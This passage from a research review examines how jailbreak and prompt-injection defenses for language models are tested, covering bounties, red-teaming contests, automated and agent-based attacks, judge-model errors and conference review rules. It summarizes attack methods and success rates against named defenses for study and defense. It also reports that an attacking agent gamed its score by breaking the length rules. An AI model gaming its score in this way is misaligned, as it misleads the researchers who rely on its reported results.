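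*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes bounties for four later systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. It classes an attack as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it gets answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks |
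|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads replies in context | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its result is far more useful than the prototype's.

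The evidence that each system was more robust than the last is weaker. At the rate of the first system in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes before the last two bounties.

The bounty's count of zero for the third system was misleading. Participants found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

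### Public competitions

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a competition in which teams built defenses to protect a secret in a model's instructions and then attacked each other's defenses. Every defense failed at least once. This format gives each team a reason to attack rival defenses hard, which authors may lack when testing their own work.

The security company Gray Swan runs larger contests with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which participants attacked agents based on 22 anonymized models. They made 1.8 million attempts and caused over 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 30 attempts. Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*. Gray Swan paid 161 of them from a pool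 of $171,800, with separate prizes for achievements such as being the first to break a model or pointing out unnecessary refusals.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest focused on prompt injection, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Participants saw the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers often lack.

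Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The share of scenarios broken is a more relevant measure when an attacker can keep trying. Successes on each model continued at a roughly steady rate, so participants hadn't run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

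A few participants had a large effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Several models might have looked safer if that person had not entered.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the attacks collected against the weaker model Qwen3 VL 235B did. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. A static test set of contest attacks will therefore make a strong model look safe if most of the attacks were collected against weak ones.

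Attacks and models change quickly, so Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August, and describes a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agent products in use. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a red-teaming challenge with $300,000 in prizes.

### What a contest can show

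A verified successful attack proves that a defense can fail under the contest's conditions. A contest with no verified successes is harder to interpret, because the result depends on who took part and what incentives they had. NIST describes contests as a unique way to assess how well systems withstand adversarial pressure, but the organizers determine much of that pressure.

Prize rules affect how participants spend their effort. Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks and paid $200 for the shortest one on each challenge, so participants had a reason to keep working on challenges they had already broken. Anthropic's first bounty paid as soon as an answer had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive, and a later bounty paid extra for more detailed answers.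 Someone with a valuable attack may also prefer to keep it secret.

The information participants receive can make a contest easier or harder than a real attack. A grader that immediately confirms success, as in Anthropic's demonstration, helps them improve their attacks, while hiding the model and the defense makes their work harder. If organizers withhold information that the threat model assumes the attacker has, participants' failure to break the defense is weak evidence that the attacker would fail.

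A paper that reports a red-teaming contest should describe the conditions as carefully as it would an automated attack. Readers need to know how many people were active rather than how many were invited, how long they worked, what they knew about the defense, and how the organizers paid them. Daily results would also help, because late successes suggest that a longer contest would have found more successful attacks.

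### Weights, endpoints and code

An author who can't afford a contest can still let other people attack the defense. The form of access decides what they can try.

| Released | Attacks it permits | Cost to the authors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any attack on the model, including gradient attacks and further training | Small after release, though testers need suitable hardware | Authors can't withdraw them, and they omit any surrounding filters |
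| Query endpoint | Attacks by people or programs that use only inputs and replies | Servers, monitoring and support for as long as it runs | The owner can change, restrict or close it |
| Code to rebuild the defense | Any attack, once a tester has a working copy | Small, apart from documentation | Training a copy may be expensive and may produce a different model |

Because Meta published the weights of Meta SecAlign, Nasr and colleagues could test it beside the ordinary Llama model and combine it with seven other defenses. Their search attack succeeded in 64% to 99% of scenarios against the combinations, compared with 96% against Meta SecAlign alone. It needed only the model's inputs and replies, so a reliable endpoint might have been enough for this test. Gradient attacks and further training would have required the weights.

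Dziemian and colleagues also included Meta SecAlign in their contest, where participants reached it through an endpoint. When the endpoint failed for a while, the count of successful attacks stopped rising. Because the model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run it elsewhere after such a failure.

CYGNET's developers didn't release its weights, so Li and colleagues had to use Gray Swan's endpoint, for 12 days in the summer of 2024. They didn't run their automated attacks on CYGNET and quoted the developers' figures instead. They couldn't be sure that the developers had used the same system prompt, so they advise against comparing those figures directly with the human results.

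CYGNET's public chat page ended a conversation when the defense detected harmful content, but the endpoint let it continue. Li and colleagues counted only successes before detection, which gave the 70.4% in their results. Including later successes raised the figure to 77.5%. A paper that offers an endpoint should therefore state how it differs from the system in the paper's experiments.

When an endpoint closes, nobody can check the published results or try a new attack on the same system. Authors can reduce this problem, and the risk that the model changes without notice, by keeping a fixed version available for a stated period and, if possible, releasing the weights when the service ends.

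An endpoint has the advantage over weights of exposing the complete running system. The fault that let 128 tokens past Anthropic's classifier was in the software around the models, so studying the weights alone would not have revealed it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks and recommend end-to-end testing.

Code is often enough for defenses that involve no training, such as Spotlighting, because a tester can add the protective text to any available model. For trained defenses, code is a weaker substitute because the tester has to pay for the training, and the authors can blame a successful attack on a faulty copy. The best combination for most academic papers is probably the exact weights and the code that runs them. A company with a proprietary system may have to offer an endpoint instead.

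### Whether release helps misuse

The main objection to this access is that it may help people cause harm. Published weights let an attacker practice in private and remove the safeguards, and published attacks may work on products in use. The added risk depends on what was already available. Meta SecAlign, for example, is based on a model whose weights were already public, so its release gave attackers little new. The objection is much stronger for a new model with dangerous abilities that no public model has.

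Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping attack research secret would be more dangerous than publishing it, because developers would keep relying on defenses that only appear to work. Li and colleagues thought their jailbreak data added little risk because similar jailbreaks were already widespread. They still removed the models' replies and many prompts about biological, chemical and computer security, and had lawyers check the rest against US export controls.

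**Harmless proxy tasks** avoid some of the danger. Sharma and colleagues chose questions whose answers weren't hazardous, and the prompt-injection contests used simulated tools. A research group could go further by training a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, then publishing everything and inviting attacks. But a proxy may be easier or harder to break than the real task. Even among the ten questions in Anthropic's first bounty, the number of reports with a successful answer ranged from four to over 30. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that resemble what a malicious user would need to ask.

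Controlled access lets selected people work with riskier material. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes the full collection. Other researchers can ask them to run an evaluation on the full set of selected attacks. This arrangement protects products in use, but independent researchers depend on the organizers' cooperation.

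Delayed release gives developers time to respond before an attack becomes public. Li and colleagues, for instance, disclosed their results to the defenses' developers before publishing the data. Delay works well for attacks that a developer can block with an update, but it helps less with released model weights, because the owner can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

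## Whether a standard automated attack could replace tailored ones

Few people can build a good attack for an unfamiliar defense, and reviewers can't call on such a person for every paper. Image-classifier researchers eased this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed program that authors can run and reviewers can ask for. Language-model researchers have published dozens of attack algorithms, but Limbach and colleagues note in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that the field has no equivalent standard test for jailbreaks.

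### How the two fields differ

Schwinn and colleagues compared the two fields in 2025. Rando, Zhang and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis the same year in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The table draws on both.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts | Text of any length, which changes at least one token at a time |
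| Limits on the attacker | A maximum change per pixel, such as 8/255 | Usually none on the text; some attackers may also retrain the model |
| Definition of success | The classifier gives the wrong label | A person or a judge model considers the reply harmful |
| Automated attacks | Reliably break undefended models and outperform people | In 2025, often failed even on undefended models and did worse than skilled people |
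| Access | Usually the full model | Often only a commercial service that may change without notice |
| Shared benchmarks | A standard attack and a leaderboard | Shared requests and judges, but varying attacks and settings |

An automated attack on an image classifier can change a pixel slightly and check whether the classifier moves closer to a mistake. Text has no equivalent small change, so an attack on a language model has to search among different texts, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Rando and colleagues add that many successful jailbreaks depend on persuasion or a long conversation, which are hard to express as a number that a program can maximize.

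The limit on pixel changes meant that everyone measured the same thing. It never described real attackers well, but a robust classifier has to resist at least small changes. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. For example, an attacker could type out harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. That reveals no meaningful weakness, but no general rule separates such tricks from attacks that should count.

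Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view, without endorsing it. On this view, resisting jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler than classification, even if it's harder to measure, because a model only has to avoid certain behavior, while a classifier has to give the right answer for every category.

### Why an unlimited attacker no longer exposes a bad test

One sanity check for image classifiers is to let the attacker change pixels without limit, which should reduce accuracy to zero. The check works because a successful attack certainly exists.

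A jailbreak attacker may already write any text, so there is no limit left to remove. No one knows in advance whether any text will succeed, because the model might refuse a particular request however it is worded, or might not know the answer. Schwinn and colleagues observe that even unlimited attacks couldn't break language models without considerable manual work. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a 0% attack success rate whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak.

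Researchers can still partly check an attack's strength by testing it where a successful input is known to exist. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Since the trigger would release the key, an attack that fails to get it is too weak. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that write attack algorithms, also used a task known to be solvable. Each algorithm chose 15 input tokens to make a model output ten random tokens. A solution exists because the input has room for an instruction to repeat those ten tokens.

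Such tests measure how well an attack program searches, but not whether it suits a particular defense, which might block exactly the kind of text the program produces.

### The case for standardizing first

Schwinn and colleagues want more researchers to simplify the problem enough to measure it. Some studies could test a single narrow harm, such as getting a model to use slurs, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. Some broad benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a poor score may reflect a design choice instead of a weak defense.

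They also want academic research to concentrate on open models. Even models with about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, remain hard to defend. For commercial models, they propose research services that keep a fixed version available for a guaranteed period. They want shared leaderboards and ask reviewers to discourage attacks without public code.

Outsiders had broken more than 50 image-classifier defenses, but Schwinn and colleagues argued that a similar wave of re-tests was unlikely for language models because of the cost. The re-tests published since then suggest they were too pessimistic. However, the team that broke 12 defenses included members of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Schwinn and colleagues may still be right that most groups lack the resources.

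The main objection to testing on a simplified problem, which its proponents also discuss, is that success there may not carry over to the real one. Some image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when someone altered the colors. People also found simple rewordings that defeated most leading language models and that automated attacks had missed.

Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or a scientific question, so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. A standard test of a narrow harm could show which training method works better, but it couldn't support a claim that a product resists misuse.

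Nasr and colleagues doubt that the history of image classifiers is a good guide. In most of computer security, they argue, people find the best attacks and use software only as an aid. Programs do the whole job when the attack is a fairly simple search, such as guessing passwords, and attacks on image classifiers were of this kind. Attacks on language models are more like ordinary hacking, in which an expert writes an attack for one target.

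Nasr and colleagues don't reject automation, since most of their own attacks were programs that shared a basic loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the search. But people chose the attack for each defense. If Nasr and colleagues are right, a standard program can prove that a defense is broken but can't replace the person who works out where to look. Schwinn and colleagues don't really dispute this, since they still consider adaptive attacks crucial. The two groups mainly disagree about where researchers should put their effort first.

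### Six properties of a standard attack

Limbach and colleagues tried to build something like AutoAttack for jailbreaks. They began with six properties that the attack should have:

- **Access:** it needs only the target's replies, because most commercial developers don't release weights.
- **Transferability:** an attack developed on one model or request also works on others.
- **Adaptability:** it uses signals from the target to adjust itself.
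- **Applicability:** it takes little manual work to set up and few queries to the target.
- **Efficiency:** its total cost is low, including any training and judging.
- **Harmfulness:** it obtains seriously harmful replies, and obtains more of them as computing increases.

One automated method trains a model to write prompts that a judge model rates as successful. Against the Circuit Breakers defense, it succeeded on 62% of 60 requests, with 512 replies allowed for each. The best existing attack tested succeeded on 32%.

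This attack is called "adapting" to distinguish it from a truly adaptive one. It changes only the inputs it produces, whereas in an adaptive attack someone first studies the defense and may change the attack's objective or its whole method.

An attack on the image-classifier defense with a separate detector for each category needed to fool only one detector, but the defense's developers gave their attack a mistaken objective. An automated attack with the same objective could have adjusted itself indefinitely without correcting that mistake.

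An adapting attack also needs some early successes to learn from. Limbach and colleagues tested two trained attackers against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed content filter. The attacker trained on a less robust model succeeded on 92.5% of requests, and the one trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0%. They suspect that the weaker model provided more useful feedback early in training, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Against a much stronger defense, an attack might never succeed and so learn nothing.

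The preference for attacks that need only a model's replies has another drawback. One such program can work on almost any product, but it doesn't use the paper and code that a real attacker could read.

### From shared requests to generated attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) credits two early benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench (both 2024), with standardizing harmful requests, judges and the way papers report results. HarmBench has the larger test set, with 400 requests. But a shared list of requests doesn't specify which attacks a new defense has to withstand.

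A later project, Jailbreak Foundry, turned published papers into 30 working attacks within one framework. Trying all 30 on every request takes a lot of compute, so the scheduling study compared ways to choose which to try first. Ranking them by past success was a good starting point on undefended models but became less reliable when the researchers added a defense. Against a defense that tries to reconstruct the user's real intent, letting a language model choose the order raised first-attempt success by 19 percentage points. Past success is therefore a poor predictor of which attack will work best on a new defense.

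Newer prompt-injection benchmarks generate attacks during the test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends AgentDojo in this way. Its program keeps a ranked list of injections. In each round, a language model looks at the best ones, guesses what kind of defense is stopping the others, and writes a new injection. The program then records how often the new injection works. After six rounds, it returns the best one it has written. The program has general descriptions of the main kinds of defense but no information about which defense it is attacking.

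Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses. On the model GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed injections but failed in 28.0% of cases against the generated ones. Another filter, DataFilter, failed in 12.6% of cases against the fixed injections and 33.4% against the generated ones. The generated attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, partly because the program has to return something new. Authors should therefore run both.

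The average also depends on what users ask for. PIGuard failed in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user let outside material, such as a to-do list on a web page, determine what the agent should do. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict an agent's actions, failed in at most 11% of cases for every type of task.

Other teams soon used AutoDojo in their defense papers. *CoDeL* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.1% for its new defense and 18.9% for Meta SecAlign. *APEX* (2026) uses AutoDojo and two other open-source attacks, and optimizes each attack separately against every defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also adapts its attacks to each defense, for up to ten rounds.

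These programs are a large improvement on fixed injections, but attacks that experts chose for a particular defense have found much more.

| Defense | Reusable program | Attack chosen by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 62% (Limbach and colleagues) | 100% |
| PIGuard | 28% on GPT-4o-mini (Ma and colleagues) | 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Meta SecAlign | 19% (*CoDeL*) | 96% |

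These comparisons are not controlled, because the models, budgets, judges and feedback differed. Even so, someone who saw only the AutoDojo result for Meta SecAlign might conclude that it stops four attacks in five, although a more determined attacker succeeded almost every time.

### When the judge is wrong

A standard attack also needs a reliable way to recognize success. For jailbreaks, this may be as hard as finding the attack.

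In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, automated judges did only slightly better than chance, but the replies were unusually hard to judge. To save money, the researchers had people label only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered about 22% of those harmful. The study is therefore strong evidence of false alarms, but it can't show how many harmful replies the judges missed.

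Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. The errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

Limbach and colleagues found that judges can overstate attack success by up to 213%, enough to turn a true rate of 20% into a reported 63%. The estimate is rough because one author labeled the sample, though that author didn't know which attack or defense had produced each reply. Correcting for this error lowered the success rate most for Circuit Breakers, the more robust of the models they checked.

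False alarms generally inflate the measured attack success rate most for strong defenses, because strong defenses produce more harmless replies for the judge to flag. With the GPT-4 error rates, a true attack success rate of 3% is measured as 12%, while a true rate of 60% would be measured as about 59%.

The style of a defense's replies also affects its measured attack success rate. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a defense makes a model refuse 65 of 100 harmful requests, answer 30 with harmless generalities and give real help with five, such a judge would put the attack success rate at 35%. A cruder defense that refuses 80 requests and gives real help with 20 would look better, at 20%, although it gives real help four times as often.

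The choice of judge can also inflate a defense's score. If a defense uses a judge model to block harmful replies and researchers score the test with the same model, the defense will appear perfect. A standard test with a public judge would make this easy to do, even by accident.

Choosing requests that are easier to judge helps only a little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, but the judges' average accuracy on that set is still only 70%.

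Tests that don't need a judge model are a better solution, and they are easier to design for prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether attackers can make a model use a particular tool with particular details, such as logging a certain blood pressure, and a program checks the result. The actions are harmless and unrelated to the user's task, so the test measures whether the model follows injected instructions, separately from whether it recognizes danger. This is close to the narrow, measurable test that Schwinn and colleagues want, so a standard attack seems more feasible for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

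### AI agents as testers

AI agents might supply some of the expertise that authors and reviewers lack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether agents could break image-classifier defenses on their own. According to *Claudini*, the best agents initially broke 21% of real defenses and 75% of simpler ones written as exercises. Those scores are now largely outdated because the models behind such agents have improved a great deal.

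In *Claudini*, researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing algorithms for attacking language models, a fixed computing budget and a score to improve. The agents repeatedly wrote and tested new algorithms. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether content breaks a safety policy. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing one.

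The other main test was on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The best new algorithms made it output a chosen word in all 50 cases, while the best existing algorithm had a success rate of 82% after tuning. The agents had developed the new algorithms on unrelated models, so this was a very strong generic attack, unlike the attack on the OpenAI model, which was built for its target.

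The researchers argue that attacks of this kind should become "the minimum bar for defense evaluation". That seems a reasonable minimum for models with public weights, but the algorithms need white-box access, so they can't test a commercial service directly. The agents mostly combined known methods and adjusted their settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks.

After one agent ran out of real improvements, it also began to game its score, for example by making its attack text longer than the rules allowed. The apparent gains didn't carry over to requests it hadn't been given. Authors who use an agent therefore need test cases that it can't access, and someone should check how it achieved its score.

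A stronger attacking model can greatly change the result. In the Google DeepMind study, 16 agents worked in pairs, shared notes and tested up to 320 injections per scenario. With 150 queries allowed, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% of attacks when the agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only 34% when they ran on the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from agents running on three weaker Gemini models, and 87% when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself.

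The organizers of a standard test based on agents would have to keep the attacking model fixed so that scores from different years are comparable, but that model would soon be much weaker than the ones available to criminals. They could add a new attacker each year and re-test the older defenses, if those were still available.

Using several attacking models also helps. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading models attack agents in 21 scenarios. Together, the three models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Attack success rates rose from at most 1% on the first attempt to between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds, though some of that increase may come simply from having more attempts.

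In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Claude failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. A standard test should therefore report results for each scenario as well as a total.

Limited access to attackers and models is a practical obstacle. The Google DeepMind researchers say that almost nobody can reproduce published adaptive attackers on new models, mostly because the attackers' developers withhold code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The only open-source attacker they could reproduce broke two of 80 scenarios. Ma and colleagues have also released AutoDojo. Commercial providers may also block the work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful queries to proprietary models for judgment often led to suspended accounts.

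Agents can already attack a defense much better than a list of old prompts can. An author could first have an agent attack the undefended model to confirm that the agent is competent, then give it the paper and the code and have it attack the defended model. Reviewers wouldn't need to run anything themselves if the author reported the attacking model, the budget and a record of the attempts.

None of these 2026 studies tested exactly that arrangement on language-model defenses. The agents in *Claudini* worked mainly from a score, AutoDojo's program gets no information about which defense it is attacking, and the Google DeepMind researchers switched off the extra defenses around their Gemini models in the main tests. A useful next experiment would be to give agents the papers and code for the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, withhold the published attacks, and count how many of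 the defenses the agents could break.

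## Whether conferences and published papers have adopted the norms

Authors have little incentive to attack their own defense thoroughly, even now that AI agents can do part of the work. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where a committee of other researchers reviews each submission. The few groups that organize the leading conferences decide what a defense paper needs to be accepted, so they could give authors a stronger incentive.

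Neither the four dominant conferences in academic computer security nor NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest in machine learning, require a defense paper to include an adaptive attack, state an attacker budget or report human red-teaming. The four security conferences are USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

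### The written rules

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* has the firmest threat-model requirement. Every paper in the track on the security and privacy of machine learning must include a threat model or an explanation of why it doesn't need one. USENIX says such papers "should" provide the same information.

CCS also expects authors to share their artifacts during review. USENIX does too, in both its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2026 conference and its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 conference. The other two security conferences, IEEE S&P (*IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*) and NDSS (in its calls), only encourage sharing. NeurIPS (2026) and ICML rely mostly on general questions about whether the evidence supports the claims.

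| Conference | Date of the rules | Threat model | Adaptive attacks, attacker budget, human testing | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Revised January 12, 2026 | Authors "should" provide one | Not required | Due at submission, with justified exceptions |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Revised July 7, 2026; machine-learning guidance undated | Authors "should" provide one | Not required | Due three days after submission, with justified exceptions |
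| ACM CCS 2026 | Undated | Required for machine-learning security, unless authors justify leaving it out | Not required | Due three days after submission, with justified exceptions |
| IEEE S&P 2026 and 2027 | Undated | Not required | Not required | Strongly encouraged |
| NDSS 2026 and 2027 | Undated | Not required | Not required | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Undated (handbook version 2026.3) | Not required | Not required | Code encouraged; some way to reproduce or verify results required |
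| ICML 2026 | Updated February 14, 2026 | Not on the review form | Not on the review form | Not on the review form |

SaTML is a smaller IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a short notice for its March 2026 meeting, the conference invites papers on new attacks and defenses and refers authors to its website for more information.

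The 2027 calls for papers are no closer to requiring adaptive attacks than the 2026 calls were. USENIX kept its threat-model wording, and neither S&P nor NDSS added a rule about how authors should test a defense.

### What a threat-model rule leaves out

USENIX and CCS expect a threat model to cover who the attacker is, which parts of the system the attacker can target, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. The imaginary research group with the 3% attack success rate could provide all four without changing its test, even though a tailored attack would still succeed on 90 of the 100 requests. Its attacker is a customer typing into a chat window, and the target is the model. The old prompts are general because they worked on several earlier models, and practical because anyone can paste them.

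The list has no item for the attacker's knowledge of the defense or the resources available to break it. Its wording also suits papers that introduce attacks better than papers that introduce defenses. ACM CCS explains generality as showing that an attack works across different model architectures or families. But the most important attack for a defense paper may be one that works only on a single defended model.

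ACM CCS also asks for threat models that could plausibly occur in practice. A reviewer might cite this to object to tests with white-box access, because customers of a commercial chatbot never see its weights. Another reviewer might cite it to insist on tests against an attacker who has read the paper, since anyone can read it after publication. The second reading has the stronger argument, but the call for papers doesn't specify which is correct.

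One CCS rule comes close to requiring an adaptive attack, because the evaluation has to be linked to the threat model. A paper that claims to stop attackers who know its defense's design shouldn't be able to support that claim with old prompts. It can still avoid running an adaptive attack by naming a weaker attacker, as the defense paper *AlcaTRAz* did. That isn't necessarily bad, because the paper then makes a smaller claim that its experiments do test.

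NeurIPS uses a checklist instead. Authors answer 16 questions with yes, no or "not applicable", add a sentence or two of justification, and publish the answers with the paper. NeurIPS rejects papers that arrive without the checklist, but a "no" is usually acceptable if the authors explain it. Four of the questions touch on the testing of defenses:

- **Do the claims match the results?** Authors should also make clear how far they expect the results to generalize.
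- **Do the authors report statistical uncertainty?** A confidence interval covers only the attacks that the authors tried.
- **How much computing did each experiment take?** The answer reveals part of the attacker budget, but not the number of attempts per request or the hours that people spent. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project took more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of failed ones, which could hint at how long they searched for a working attack.
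- **What did human participants see and earn?** Authors who pay people to attack a model have to report the instructions and the compensation. They don't have to hire anyone in the first place.

Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML could still demand an adaptive attack under the general rules. ICML asks its reviewers to consider "whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments", and a static test set doesn't test the hypothesis that a defense stops informed attackers. But only a reviewer who already knows that static tests are inadequate will apply the rule this way. S&P accepted Sabre, the image-classifier defense with an impossible accuracy figure, despite general standards of soundness.

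The scoring guides at both conferences let reviewers recommend accepting papers with limited testing. NeurIPS describes a "borderline accept" as a solid paper whose strengths outweigh weaknesses such as "limited evaluation", and ICML gives the same example for a "weak accept". This makes sense for most machine-learning papers but not for defense papers, because a defense tested only against weak attacks can look more effective than it is.

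### What reviewers can do with the artifacts

Artifact rules could matter more than threat-model rules, because a reviewer who has the defended model can attack it. ACM CCS requires artifacts for any paper that depends on an implementation or an experiment, which includes nearly every defense paper. Its committee may reject a paper if the authors withhold, without a convincing reason, something reviewers need to evaluate a central claim. USENIX warns that it will reject even a conditionally accepted paper if the authors don't share their artifacts and lack a satisfactory reason.

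USENIX also freezes artifacts three days after the submission deadline, and ACM CCS rejects papers whose authors update their artifacts later. Reviewers therefore have a fixed version to evaluate, which Carlini lacked in the dispute over Sabre.

All these policies allow exceptions. In 2026 USENIX let authors withhold artifacts to prevent attackers from using adversarial methods before defenses are in place, and CCS has a similar exception. Authors who attacked their own defense could use such an exception to withhold the attack code, and readers could not then judge the attack, as with JBShield.

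USENIX's 2027 policy handles this better. Authors who can't publish an artifact because it might be misused should still submit it privately if at all possible, and note that it will stay private. Reviewers can then examine the attack. ACM CCS suggests partial or redacted artifacts when authors can't share everything, which is less useful because a redacted attack may not run.

Model weights are much larger than the artifacts these policies seem designed for. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign about 140. NeurIPS accepts supplementary files of up to 100 megabytes, although authors may also link to anonymous external material. ACM CCS lets authors replace a dataset of more than about a gigabyte with a representative subset if they can't host all of it anonymously. This doesn't work for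 model weights, because an attack needs the whole model, but the chairs may be able to provide storage for artifacts that can't be reduced.

Anonymous review makes it hard for authors to offer an endpoint where reviewers can attack the defense. CCS forbids hosting that lets authors change the content or track visitors, and USENIX requires anonymous links without tracking. An ordinary endpoint allows both, since whoever runs it can swap the model and read every prompt, including reviewers' attacks as they happen. A conference could avoid this by running the endpoint itself or asking a neutral host to do so. NeurIPS is more flexible and lists access to a hosted model among the ways to make results reproducible.

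Confidentiality rules also restrict reviewers from giving an AI agent a paper and its code and having it build an attack. ACM CCS prohibits reviewers from sharing any part of a manuscript, including code, with a third-party AI service. NeurIPS prohibits sharing submitted code with any language model it hasn't approved, and its separate track for evaluations and datasets bans reviewers from using AI at all. These rules protect unpublished work, and for now they leave it to authors to run attacks with agents.

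For the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027, artifacts were due on August 28, 2026, the first rejections on October 6, and the final decisions on December 3. Reviewers had 39 days before the first rejections and 97 days overall, which is long enough to build an attack. But they are volunteers with other papers to read, and they may not have the hardware to run a large model. None of the six conferences requires reviewers to run anything. NeurIPS advises reviewers who run submitted code to isolate it from the rest of their computer, because it may be malicious.

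After acceptance, a separate committee may examine a paper's artifacts. At USENIX, the committee verifies that they are publicly available and, if the authors want, that they work and reproduce the results. CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS offer similar checks. These checks might have caught the missing operation that Tramèr and colleagues found in one paper's attack code. But the committee isn't instructed to look for a stronger attack, so if it reran the imaginary group's experiment, it would get 3% again and confirm that the result is reproducible.

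### Asking for another attack during review

A reviewer who doesn't want to build an attack can ask the authors to build one, but the authors can respond only if the conference's revision process allows it.

| Conference | Most new work that reviewers can readily request | Time for it |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Edits such as clarifications and a discussion of limitations | 12 days |
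| ACM CCS 2026 | Minor revisions, including minor experiments | Seven to eight weeks |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | New results that help to clarify open questions | 11 days |
| NDSS 2027 | Major revisions, including new experiments | Three or four weeks |
| NeurIPS 2026 | New results in a written reply, without a revised paper | Five days, then a week of discussion |
| ICML 2026 | Written replies in a discussion | Two weeks |

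NDSS has one of the weakest artifact policies of the four security conferences but the best procedure for getting an adaptive attack into a paper. Its reviewers can ask for revisions, including new experiments, and accept the paper if the revisions are satisfactory. Authors get three or four weeks, which is short for studying a defense and trying several attacks but far more realistic than the five days at NeurIPS.

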